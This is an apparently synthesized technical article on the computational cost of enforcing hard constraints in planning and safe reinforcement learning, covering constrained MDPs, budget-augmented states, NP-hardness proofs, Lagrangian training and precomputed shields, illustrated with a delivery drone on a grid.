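# The computational cost of enforcing hard constraints at every decision in planning and safe reinforcement learning

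## Decisions, hard constraints and how their cost is counted

An agent is a program that chooses a sequence of actions in pursuit of a goal. A hard constraint is a rule that the agent must never break, or may break only with a probability proven to stay within a set limit, however much it could gain by breaking it. To keep such a rule, the agent must rule out forbidden actions each time it acts, which takes computing time and memory. Engineers can have most of this computation done before the agent starts or leave it until each decision, and the choice affects how large a problem the agent can handle and how quickly it can react.

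Most of the methods come from planning and reinforcement learning. Planning computes good actions from a given model of the environment, while reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines safe reinforcement learning as trying to maximise reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment".

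### A drone on a grid

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as an example, which also serves to introduce the vocabulary here. The drone flies over a town drawn as a grid, with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. Some cells contain buildings. At each step the drone moves north, east, south or west, but a south-west wind makes the result uncertain. If it goes north from 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it into 5B, which contains a building.

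This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It has a set of states S (the cells), a set of actions A (the four directions), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). The drone might earn a large reward for delivering its package and lose a little for every step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there.

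A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. A planner can calculate it from P and r. A reinforcement learner starts without knowing them, so it has to try actions, and some of those actions make it hit a wall. Penalising collisions only partly helps. In one of the demonstrations by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone guided only by penalties learned to avoid collisions after having many, while a drone with a component that blocked unsafe actions never collided.

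### What a constraint promises

A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions c(s, a) to the model, each with a limit. A cost might be 1 when the drone hits a building and 0 otherwise, or it might be the battery charge that a move uses. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms the limit can take, which differ most in what they guarantee about a single flight.

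| Kind of constraint | Requirement | For the drone | Hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[total cost] ≤ d | Flights use at most 100 units of charge on average | No |
| Probability of harm | Pr(harm at any step) ≤ δ | At most one flight in 1,000 ends in a collision | Yes, if proven |
| Budget | Pr(cost so far ≤ B at every step) = 1 | No flight ever uses more than 100 units | Yes |
| Forbidden state | Pr(state is forbidden) = 0 at every step | The drone never enters a building's cell | Yes |

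The first and third rows differ greatly. If half of all flights need 60 units of charge and the other half need 120, the average is 90 and the expected-cost limit holds, yet half the drones run out of power in the air. As McMahan and Zhu (2023) write in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". They prove that a policy that is optimal under an expected-cost or probability limit can exceed a budget by any amount. Setting a smaller budget adds a safety margin, but the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the real budget.

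A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of harm. The probability of at least one collision is never more than the expected number of collisions, so keeping the expected number below 0.001 also keeps the probability below 0.001. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to define a cost function. Over T + 1 steps, an unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe one costs −δ/(T + 1). If the expected total is at most zero, the probability of ever being unsafe is at most δ. With a discount factor below 1, the guarantee is slightly weaker because later violations count for less. A limit on the probability of a violation does not put the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. If one flight in 1,000 strays into closed airspace and stays there for ten steps, the probability of a violation is 0.001, but the expected number of unsafe steps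 is 0.01.

It also matters whether a probability limit covers one step or the whole flight. A drone that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, stays safe throughout a 1,000-step flight only about 37% of the time.

An expected-cost limit is as strict as any of the others in one case, when costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because the average can then be zero only if every run has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trains agents under such constraints. An idealised form of its training method converges to a zero-cost policy in any finite MDP, and the practical form approximates the idealised one. A learning algorithm can thus aim to satisfy a hard constraint without guaranteeing that it holds at each decision during training.

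Researchers use the word "hard" differently. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reserve it for constraints that hold with certainty. They put probabilistic constraints a level below and class expected-cost limits as soft constraints, which an agent is encouraged but not required to satisfy. Kushwaha and colleagues sometimes apply "hard" to any limit in a constrained MDP, including one on expected cost. The definition at the start of this section covers the upper two of Brunke and colleagues' three levels, because both require a proof and the computation goes into that proof.

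*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with car collisions or voltage limits in a power grid, and soft constraints where the system can recover, as when a vehicle goes slightly too fast. Hard enforcement needs an accurate model and makes the agent more cautious.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

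The check that needs the least computation tests only whether the next cell contains a building. Suppose the drone is in 3A and wants to go east. Cell 4A is empty, so the move passes the check. But in the part of the grid that Könighofer and colleagues work through, the drone can leave 4A only by going north or east. Going east takes it into the building that fills 5A and 5B, and if it goes north, the wind may push it into 5B. The move from 3A causes no collision itself, but afterwards the drone's safety depends on the wind.

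Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment can force a collision from it whatever the agent does. The dangerous cells extend outwards from the building, some one step from a forced collision and others two or three. A forbidden-state constraint rules out all of them. A probability limit might allow 4A if the wind rarely blows hard enough to force a collision, since the drone can still go north and will usually avoid one.

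Real aircraft have the same problem. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every path the aircraft can physically fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so it can be in such a state while still some distance from the rock face. The same can happen with budgets. A drone may be well within its battery limit but already too far from any landing site to reach one on its remaining charge.

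Pruning is one way to find the dead ends. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) first removes every state in which no action is safe. It then removes every state whose remaining actions all lead to removed states, and repeats this step until nothing changes. It prunes only for hard limits, such as the load factor beyond which the vehicle fails physically, and not for soft operating limits.

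An agent can also look ahead from its current state while it is running. The look-ahead h is the number of future steps a check considers. If h is too small, the check misses dead ends further off, but a larger h requires more computation.

### Four computing costs and one ratio

The *synthesis cost* is the computing done once, before the agent acts. For example, the drone might work out which of the four moves are safe in each cell. The *per-decision cost* is the time the drone spends on constraints whenever it chooses a move, whether it looks up the answer or calculates it.

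*Memory* is measured separately from time. A table with one bit for each of four moves in each of 36 cells takes only 144 bits, but tables for realistic problems can be too large to fit in a machine's memory. McMahan and Zhu reject the most obvious way of enforcing a budget, a policy that takes the complete record of past costs as its input, because the time to compute it and the memory to store it would both grow faster than exponentially.

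The last cost is the *cost of updating* a check when the model changes. If a crane goes up in cell 3D, a precomputed table is wrong until someone recomputes at least part of it, whereas a drone that looks ahead at each step needs only a corrected map. A method that needs very little computation per decision can therefore need a lot overall in a town where the skyline keeps changing. The check must be updated for the constraint to stay hard because, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, the guarantee is always relative to the model.

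The *overhead share* is the time spent on constraints divided by the time the agent takes to choose an action without them. If the drone's policy takes 10 milliseconds to pick a move and the check takes 1, the share is 10%. With a simpler policy that needs only 0.1 milliseconds, the same check has a share of 1,000%. The share can therefore fall just because the rest of the agent has become slower. It also does not show whether the drone reacts in time. A drone that must act 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each decision. The slower policy misses that deadline because it takes 11 milliseconds with the check, while the simpler one takes only 1.1 milliseconds despite its much higher share.

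### What makes the costs grow

The computation needed to enforce hard constraints at each decision depends mainly on the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, the look-ahead h, the number of constraints k, and the number of steps the agent has already taken. How much each one matters depends on how the computation grows with it.

| Growth | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (n) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
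| Polynomial (here n²) | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Exponential (here 2ⁿ) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

The same question can fall into different rows depending on the algorithm. To learn whether the drone can stay safe for 20 steps, a program could try all 4²⁰ sequences of moves, about 1.1 trillion before counting the wind. It could instead calculate the lowest possible risk for every cell one step ahead, use those figures to get the risk two steps ahead, and so on. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the numbers of states, actions and steps. For the drone, that is 36 × 4 × 20 = 2,880 small calculations.

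The number of states, |S|, grows exponentially with the number of things the model tracks. A second drone over the same town raises it from 36 to 36², or 1,296, and five drones raise it to about 60 million. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods for computing shields, the components that block unsafe actions, can handle billions of states, but that real applications may have far more. They recommend leaving out of the model anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination.

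Some constraints add little computation, and others add a prohibitive amount. Each additional forbidden zone adds one test per move. A budget requires the drone to keep track of how much it has already used. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without this memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps. If the battery has 100 possible levels, the 36 cells become 3,600 combinations of cell and charge, and a second budget of the same size raises that to 360,000. The number of steps already taken matters for a similar reason. A running total takes little memory however long the flight lasts, but if a rule depends on the exact route, the number of possible histories multiplies with every move.

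A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, so every known method for solving NP-hard problems exactly has a running time that grows explosively in the worst case. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

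McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under a budget is NP-hard. Even a drone that must decide, parcel by parcel, which deliveries to accept on one battery charge faces the knapsack problem, the NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

NP-hard problems do not necessarily take exponential time, however. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), on the same blog, describes OpenAI's October 2026 proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying a certain kind of logical formula, needs time 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c > 0. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that, though still faster than any polynomial. Older papers that used the hypothesis to infer exponential running times no longer support those conclusions, but their NP-hardness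 results still hold.

### Reward lost is a different quantity

In this literature, "cost" can refer to lost reward as well as computation. An agent that obeys a constraint may earn less reward than one that ignores it. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that attaches a multiplier to each constraint. A high multiplier means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the quantity that the constraint limits.

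Another demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates how a constraint's effect on reward can change while the computation needed to enforce it stays about the same. A drone had to deliver a package while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. Its shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a collision risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Under the zero-risk shield, the drone flew all the way round the buildings and ended with a lower reward. Under the other two, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and got more reward than it did with no shield. All three shields calculate collision probabilities in the same way and differ only in the threshold applied at the end, so they should have needed about the same amount of computation. Enforcing a constraint can also take time without affecting reward, as when a drone checks its battery limit before every move but no flight comes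 near that limit.

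## Solving constrained Markov decision processes before acting

When engineers have a full model of the environment, they can build the constraints into the policy before the agent acts. The agent then looks up each action in a precomputed table and doesn't need to check the constraints separately. The computation needed to build the table depends on the type of constraint. A limit on expected cost adds little computation, but with two or more budgets that must hold at every step, finding even one policy that satisfies them is NP-hard.

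### A linear program over visits

Linear programming maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and computers can do it in polynomial time. To apply it to a constrained MDP, a planner describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, write x(s, a) for the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure. If α(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the task is to choose values of x that

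- maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), the expected total reward;
- satisfy Σₐ x(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′;
- satisfy Σ cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every constraint i from 1 to k;
- are never negative.

Each state has a flow equation, which requires that, apart from the discount, the agent acts in that state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. The program has |S||A| variables and |S| flow equations, and each of the k cost limits adds one row but no variables. For the drone, with 36 cells and four moves, there are 144 variables and 36 flow equations. A flight with a fixed number of steps H needs a larger program that counts visits separately at each step, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains. For 20 steps, the drone's program has 2,880 variables.

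In the policy given by the solution, the probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

Dolgov and Durfee give the example of a delivery vehicle that can be in good condition, a year older, or broken. The discount factor is 0.9 and each condition is equally likely at the start. Without cost limits, the best policy delivers appliances when the vehicle is in good condition, services it when it is a year older, and repairs it when it is broken. Under this policy, the discounted numbers of visits to the three conditions are about 4.91, 4.75 and 0.33, respectively. In the flow equation, the second figure is the sum of 1/3 for starting in that condition and 0.9 × 4.91 for arriving from the first, which is about 4.75.

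The same program can enforce a forbidden-state constraint exactly, since McMahan and Zhu point out that this is a special case of an expected-cost limit, set to zero. The flow into a building's cell must then be zero, so the solution cannot include any move that might end there. If this leaves a neighbouring cell with no usable moves, the flow into that cell must also be zero, and the same applies to cells farther out. The flow equations therefore rule out dead ends at any distance, with no look-ahead at run time.

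### Why at most k states need a random choice

Under an expected-cost limit, choosing at random can earn more than always making the same choice. Suppose the drone can take a fast route that earns 10 and uses 120 units of charge, or a slow one that earns 6 and uses 60, and it may use 90 units on average. Always taking the fast route exceeds the limit, and always taking the slow one earns only 6. Tossing a coin to pick the route earns 8 and uses 90 units on average, which meets the limit.

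The number of such coin tosses stays small because any linear program with n rows that has an optimal solution has one with at most n non-zero variables. The vehicle's program has three rows, and its solution has three non-zero values, one for each condition, so the policy is deterministic. Limiting the expected discounted number of services to 4 would add a row, which would allow a fourth non-zero value. The vehicle could then choose randomly between two actions in one condition, perhaps skipping some services.

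With k limits, the linear program has |S| + k rows, so a basic optimal solution has at most |S| + k non-zero values. If the agent has some chance of starting in every state, each state needs at least one of these values, which leaves at most k extra actions across all states. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves the same bound for a broader class of discounted problems, including some with infinitely many states. For limits on long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that some optimal policy randomises in at most k states.

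To act on the finished policy, the agent looks up its current state in a table and, in at most k states, also draws a random number to choose an action. The time this takes doesn't depend on how many limits the planner included or how long the agent has been acting. The table stores one action per state, plus the extra actions and probabilities for states where the choice is random.

The agent can make its only random choice at the start, when it picks a deterministic policy to follow from then on. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows this for long-run average costs in systems where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent needs at most r + 1 policies to choose from, where r is the number of independent constraints that bind at the optimum. If only two of ten limits bind, three policies are enough. Because each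 run follows a single policy, the limits hold on average across runs but may not hold within any one run.

Dolgov and Durfee note that, unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained MDP generally has no policy that is best from every starting state. So if the drone's depot moves, the planner may have to solve the program again, even though the town and the limits are the same.

### Deterministic policies and strict budgets

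Random choices are sometimes unacceptable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Requiring a single action in each state makes the problem NP-hard even with one limit on expected cost. The planner can no longer mix two policies to meet the limit exactly, so it has to search among deterministic policies, of which the drone has 4³⁶, or about 5 × 10²¹.

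If a budget must hold at every moment, choosing actions at random never increases the reward a policy can achieve. McMahan and Zhu prove this by taking any randomised policy that stays within the budget and replacing each random choice with whichever of its possible actions leads to the most reward. The new policy earns at least as much, and it stays within the budget because it can produce only histories that the old policy could also produce.

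Linear programming still does not work for such budgets, because the best achievable reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. If a delivery needs exactly 20 units of charge, cutting the drone's budget from 20 to 19.99 reduces its reward from the full amount to zero. Under an expected-cost limit, the same cut would only make the drone deliver slightly less often.

Finding the most rewarding policy under one strict budget is NP-hard, but McMahan shows that a planner can find some policy that stays within the budget in time proportional to H|S|²|A|. The planner ignores rewards and works backwards from the last step to minimise the highest possible cost. With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard.

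McMahan and Zhu prove this by a reduction from Partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, suppose a drone has two batteries, each holding 5 units of charge, and must make six trips that need 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 units. It chooses one battery for each trip. This is a deterministic MDP with one state, two actions and six steps. The trips need 10 units in total, so the drone can complete them only if each battery supplies exactly 5. One solution is to use the first battery for the 3-unit trip and one of the 2-unit trips, and the second battery for the rest.

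We can turn any list of numbers into a list of trips in this way, with each battery holding half the total. A policy that stays within both budgets exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. A polynomial-time method for finding such policies would therefore solve Partition, the problem of deciding whether such a split exists, in polynomial time.

Accepting a lower reward does not make the problem easier. If the drone earns a reward of 1 for completing its trips, an algorithm that guarantees any positive fraction of the best reward still has to find a policy that stays within both budgets.

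### Adding the spent budget to the state

The trips in the example are easy to plan because each battery has supplied between 0 and 5 units after any trip, which gives at most 36 combinations. With 60 trips and two 50-unit batteries, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences of choices but only 51², or 2,601, combinations of spent charge. Two sequences that have drawn the same charge from each battery leave the drone with the same options, so the planner can treat them as one.

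McMahan and Zhu turn the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP whose states each pair an original state with the cost accumulated so far. Starting from zero cost, the planner adds every pair the agent can reach through actions whose highest possible cost keeps the total within the budget. It can then solve the enlarged MDP with any standard method. Some actions stay within the budget but lead to a state where every available action could exceed it. The planner finds these dead ends by working backwards from the last step, and the resulting policy avoids them.

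The table below assumes 100 states (|S|), four actions (|A|) with fixed costs, a run of 50 steps (H) and budgets of 20. Costs are non-negative whole numbers, so each budget has 21 possible levels of spending, from 0 to 20. The table uses McMahan and Zhu's formulas, in which planning time grows with H|S|²|A|nD and storage with H|S|D, where n is the number of different costs an action can incur and D is the number of different spending totals.

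| Budgets | Augmented states | Table entries | Planning steps, roughly | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 105,000 | 42 million | 1 counter update, 1 lookup |
| 2 | 44,100 | 2.2 million | 882 million | 2 counter updates, 1 lookup |
| 3 | 926,100 | 46 million | 18.5 billion | 3 counter updates, 1 lookup |

These are upper limits because the agent may be unable to reach some combinations. Each extra budget multiplies planning time and memory by 21 but adds only one counter update to each decision. At one byte per entry, the table for three budgets takes 46 megabytes, which fits in memory on most computers. Five budgets would give 408 million augmented states and about 20 billion table entries.

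The number of augmented states depends on the unit of measurement as well as the number of budgets. If the planner measures the same three budgets in tenths of a unit, each has 201 levels and there are 812 million augmented states. McMahan and Zhu show that when each cost can be written in b bits, D is at most H^k × 2^((b+1)k). Planning therefore takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and costs need few bits. They add that the method is technically efficient on any real computer, because real computers use a fixed number of bits, but that it can still require too much computation to be practical.

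They also timed the exact method in the worst case. Their test problems had one state, two actions, one budget and random fractional costs, so nearly every sequence of choices had a different total cost. With only 15 steps, the method took about a minute.

### Approximations that take polynomial time

McMahan and Zhu reduce the number of totals by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, so the agent's recorded spending is slightly lower than its real spending. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may overspend by up to a chosen amount ε. On the same kind of test problem, the method planned 100 steps in about two seconds when the allowed overrun was 10%, and took at most 0.0008 seconds when it was 100%.

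To enforce a hard constraint, the planner has to run the same algorithm with the budget reduced by ε, so that the agent never exceeds the real budget. The agent's reward is then guaranteed only to match the best possible under the smaller budget, which may be much less than the best possible under the real one because of the jumps described earlier. In the tests, the policies that kept within the budget achieved nearly as much reward as those that could exceed it, even in the worst of ten trials at each length.

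McMahan's 2024 algorithm rounds rewards instead of costs. It computes the lowest cost at which the agent can earn each total reward, then picks the highest total whose cost is within the budget. Rounding therefore affects only the reward, and the policy satisfies the cost limit exactly. The algorithm produces deterministic policies and handles either an expected-cost limit or a strict budget, but only one constraint. With two constraints, the reduction from Partition rules out any such guarantee in polynomial time unless P = NP.

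*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers any fixed number of constraints, including mixtures of expected-cost limits, strict budgets and limits on the probability of overspending. The agent keeps track of an allowance for future costs and divides it among the possible next states. Tracking only the budget already spent would not be enough, because expected cost also depends on outcomes that could have happened but didn't. Suppose the drone may use 10 more units on average, its next move uses 1, and there is a 10% chance of wind. It could allow itself 8 units afterwards if the air is calm and 18 if it is windy, since 1 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 10. For a probability limit, the allowance is a share of the permitted risk.

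Choosing the best allowances is as hard as the knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds them during planning. During the run, the agent looks up an action together with an allowance for each possible next state, then keeps the allowance for the state it reaches. Each decision is still a lookup, but each table entry may have to hold one allowance for every state.

In the next table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and c and r are the largest cost and reward.

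| Method | Constraints covered | What it relaxes | Planning time grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and Zhu | Fixed number of strict budgets | Each budget, by up to ε | H^(4k+1) S² A (c/ε)^(2k) |
| McMahan, 2024 | One expected-cost limit or strict budget | Reward, by up to ε | H⁷ S⁵ A (r/ε)³ |
| McMahan, 2025 | Fixed number of mixed limits | Each limit, by up to ε | H^(6k+1) S^(4k+2) A (c/ε)^(3k) |

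All three are polynomial for a fixed number of constraints, but the exponents are large. For 100 states and 50 steps, H⁷S⁵ alone is about 8 × 10²¹. These are worst-case bounds, so a program may finish much sooner, but they do not guarantee that it will finish in a reasonable time. The bounds are especially large for strict probability limits. A limit of one collision in 1,000 flights is meaningful only if ε is well below 0.001. With one constraint, the 2025 bound grows with 1/ε³, which is a trillion when ε is 0.0001.

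In the 2025 bound, each additional constraint multiplies the running time by H⁶S⁴ and other factors. McMahan proves that some growth of this kind is unavoidable unless P = NP, because finding a policy that satisfies all the constraints to within ε is NP-hard when their number grows as even a small power of the problem size.

### Limits that apply again after every step

An expected-cost limit normally applies only from the start of a run, so a policy can satisfy it by keeping expected costs very low early on and letting them become high later. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a stricter rule, which requires the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run to stay below a limit that depends on the current state, after every possible history.

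When the limit on future cost differs between states, the agent may need to remember earlier states. In one of the paper's examples, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where one action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the rewarding action, because it would also take that action in runs that started in state 1. If the policy also depends on the starting state, it can take the action after state 2 and earn γ/2 on average.

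Gan and Mandal prove that finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may slightly exceed the limits. Their proof encodes a 3-SAT formula, in which each clause lists three literals (a variable or its negation) and at least one must be true. The agent starts at a random clause, chooses one of its literals and moves to a state shared by all clauses that mention that literal's variable. In that state, the rewards and limits favour one action for clauses that need the variable to be true and another for clauses that need it to be false. A memoryless policy must act the same way whichever clause the agent came from, so a policy that earns the full reward corresponds to an assignment that satisfies the whole formula. Approximation does not help because the proof uses a version of 3-SAT in which it is already NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those far from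 satisfiable.

Allowing memory makes the problem easier. For a fixed discount factor, Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ. The agent stores a target for its future reward and cost instead of its whole history. At each step it solves a linear program that turns this target into probabilities for its next action and a new target for each state it might reach. The work per decision does not grow with the length of the run, but each decision requires solving a linear program, whereas the earlier methods needed only a lookup.

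The computation in the planning stage also grows quickly with the number of costs. This stage uses a grid of points to work out which combinations of reward and cost are achievable in each state. With a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the grid has about 4 million points per state, and a second kind of cost would raise this to about 8 billion. Gan and Mandal's software searches only for the corners of the achievable region instead of checking every point. Their published example has four states and five actions.

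### Putting a price on cost during training

Lagrangian methods avoid both large tables and run-time checks by penalising the agent for cost while it learns. The agent maximises r(s, a) − λc(s, a), where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. If the average cost is above the limit d, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls, though never below zero. With several constraints, each has its own λ. Altman (1998) analysed this approach together with the dual of the linear program over visits. Each λ corresponds to a cost constraint in the program over visits.

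A penalty of 1/15 per unit of charge makes the drone's two routes equally good, since the fast route is worth 10 − 120/15 = 2 and the slow one 6 − 60/15 = 2. At any lower penalty, the drone always takes the fast route and uses 120 units, so the penalty rises. At any higher penalty, it always takes the slow route and uses 60, so the penalty falls. The drone can average 90 units only by mixing the two routes, and training may swing between them without settling on the mixture.

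Several methods try to reduce these swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, with a feedback controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The method reduced oscillation in simulated environments. Limits that apply separately in each state are harder to handle because every state needs its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates these multipliers with a neural network. Ordinary multiplier updates make such a network oscillate severely, so the method adds a quadratic penalty to stabilize training.

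All this computation takes place during training. Afterwards the agent only runs its policy, so the constraints add nothing to the time per decision, however many there are. If a limit changes, the policy needs further training.

A Lagrangian method that limits expected cost doesn't guarantee that any single run stays within the limit, even if training finds the best possible policy. McMahan and Zhu's proof contains a simple example. Suppose the first leg of a drone's flight uses either 0 or 100 units of charge, with equal probability, and the drone can then make a delivery that uses another 100. If it ignores what the first leg used and delivers half the time, it uses 100 units on average and meets an expected-cost limit of 100, but a quarter of its flights use 200. A drone that tracked its charge use could deliver only when the first leg had used nothing. It would make just as many deliveries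 on average and never use more than 100 units, and the tracking would take one addition per leg.

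## Shields computed in advance

Engineers who build constraints into a policy have to plan or train again whenever the task changes. A shield keeps the constraints separate from the policy. Engineers compute once which actions are safe in each state, and any agent can then choose among them, even while it is still learning its task. Nearly all the computation still happens before the first decision.

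### The safety game

A rule that the agent must never break has to hold for every possible outcome, however unlikely. Engineers can therefore drop the probabilities from the MDP and let an opponent, called the environment, choose among the possible outcomes of each action, which turns the MDP into a two-player safety game. On the drone's grid, the drone picks a move, and the wind then either diverts it or leaves it on course. The drone wins if it can stay out of the buildings forever, whatever the wind does.

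Könighofer and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting from the set of unsafe states. In each round, their algorithm adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into the set. It stops when a round adds nothing. The added states are the dangerous ones, and the states still outside the set form the winning region.

Suppose the only building fills 5A, 5B and 5C, and the drone can move only north or east. The wind may turn either move into a diagonal move north-east.

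| Round | Cell | Going north can lead to | Going east can lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A | 4B or 5B | 5A or 5B | Dangerous |
| 1 | 4B | 4C or 5C | 5B or 5C | Dangerous |
| 2 | 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | Dangerous |
| 3 | 2A | 2B or 3B | 3A or 3B | Safe if the drone goes north |

In round 1, the algorithm marks 4A and 4B as dangerous because both moves from each cell can end in the building. Neither move from 3A can reach the building directly, but both can take the drone to one of those cells, so round 2 adds 3A. In round 3, every remaining cell has a move that can't lead to a dangerous cell, such as going north from 2A, so the algorithm stops.

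The shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. Here it blocks east in 2A, 3B and 4C and allows both moves in the other safe cells. Every safe cell has at least one permitted move, so the drone can stay safe forever. It only needs to check one step ahead because the table already marks dead ends such as 4A as forbidden.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of shield is also maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway.

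The computation grows linearly with the size of the game graph, which has a vertex for each position in the game and an edge for each possible move. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the bound as O(|V| + |E|), where |V| is the number of vertices and |E| the number of edges. To stay within this bound, the program keeps a counter for each state showing how many of its actions are still safe. When a state becomes dangerous, the program follows the edges into it backwards, crosses off the actions that could lead there and lowers the counters. A state becomes dangerous when its counter reaches zero. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) uses counters in this way, so that the work depends only on the edges leading into the growing set of dangerous states. Rescanning the whole graph in every round could take much longer, because there may be almost as many rounds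 as states. With 36 cells, two moves and two outcomes per move, the drone's program has at most 144 outcomes to examine.

### Limiting the chance of harm

In the safety game, a single unlikely gust is enough to rule out a cell. Engineers who can accept a small risk keep the probabilities and calculate x(s, h), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of state s:

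- x(s, h) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- x(s, 0) = 0 for every other state;
- x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′, h − 1) otherwise.

A dynamic program, which solves a problem by building on the answers to smaller ones, computes each action's risk, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

If the wind diverts one move in ten, the two moves from 3A have these risks:

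| Look-ahead h | Going north | Going east |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 or more | 0.01 | 0.181 |

Going east usually takes the drone to 4A, where it has to pass the building twice on its way north, with a 10% chance of a collision each time. A shield that looks only one step ahead misses this risk. With a threshold of 5%, a shield that looks at least two steps ahead blocks east and permits north, so the drone is allowed to use a cell that the safety game ruled out completely.

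As in the earlier 20-step example, the running time is linear in |S|, |A| and h if each action has only a few possible outcomes. The program needs to store only the values from the previous step.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend limiting the look-ahead to, for example, the length of the mission or the expected battery life. Over unlimited time, even a very rare event will happen, so a shield with unlimited look-ahead would block almost as many actions as the safety game does.

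The threshold applies separately to each decision. Heck and colleagues point out that an agent can take one permitted risk after another until its total risk exceeds the limit. A shield with a 5% threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of runs end in harm.

### Looking up actions at run time

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that calculates the risk of every action in every state before training and stores the results. The user then sets a risk threshold to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and can change it without recalculating the risks. At each decision, a short function converts the agent's observation into a state of the model, for example by rounding a drone's coordinates to a grid cell, and the shield looks up that state.

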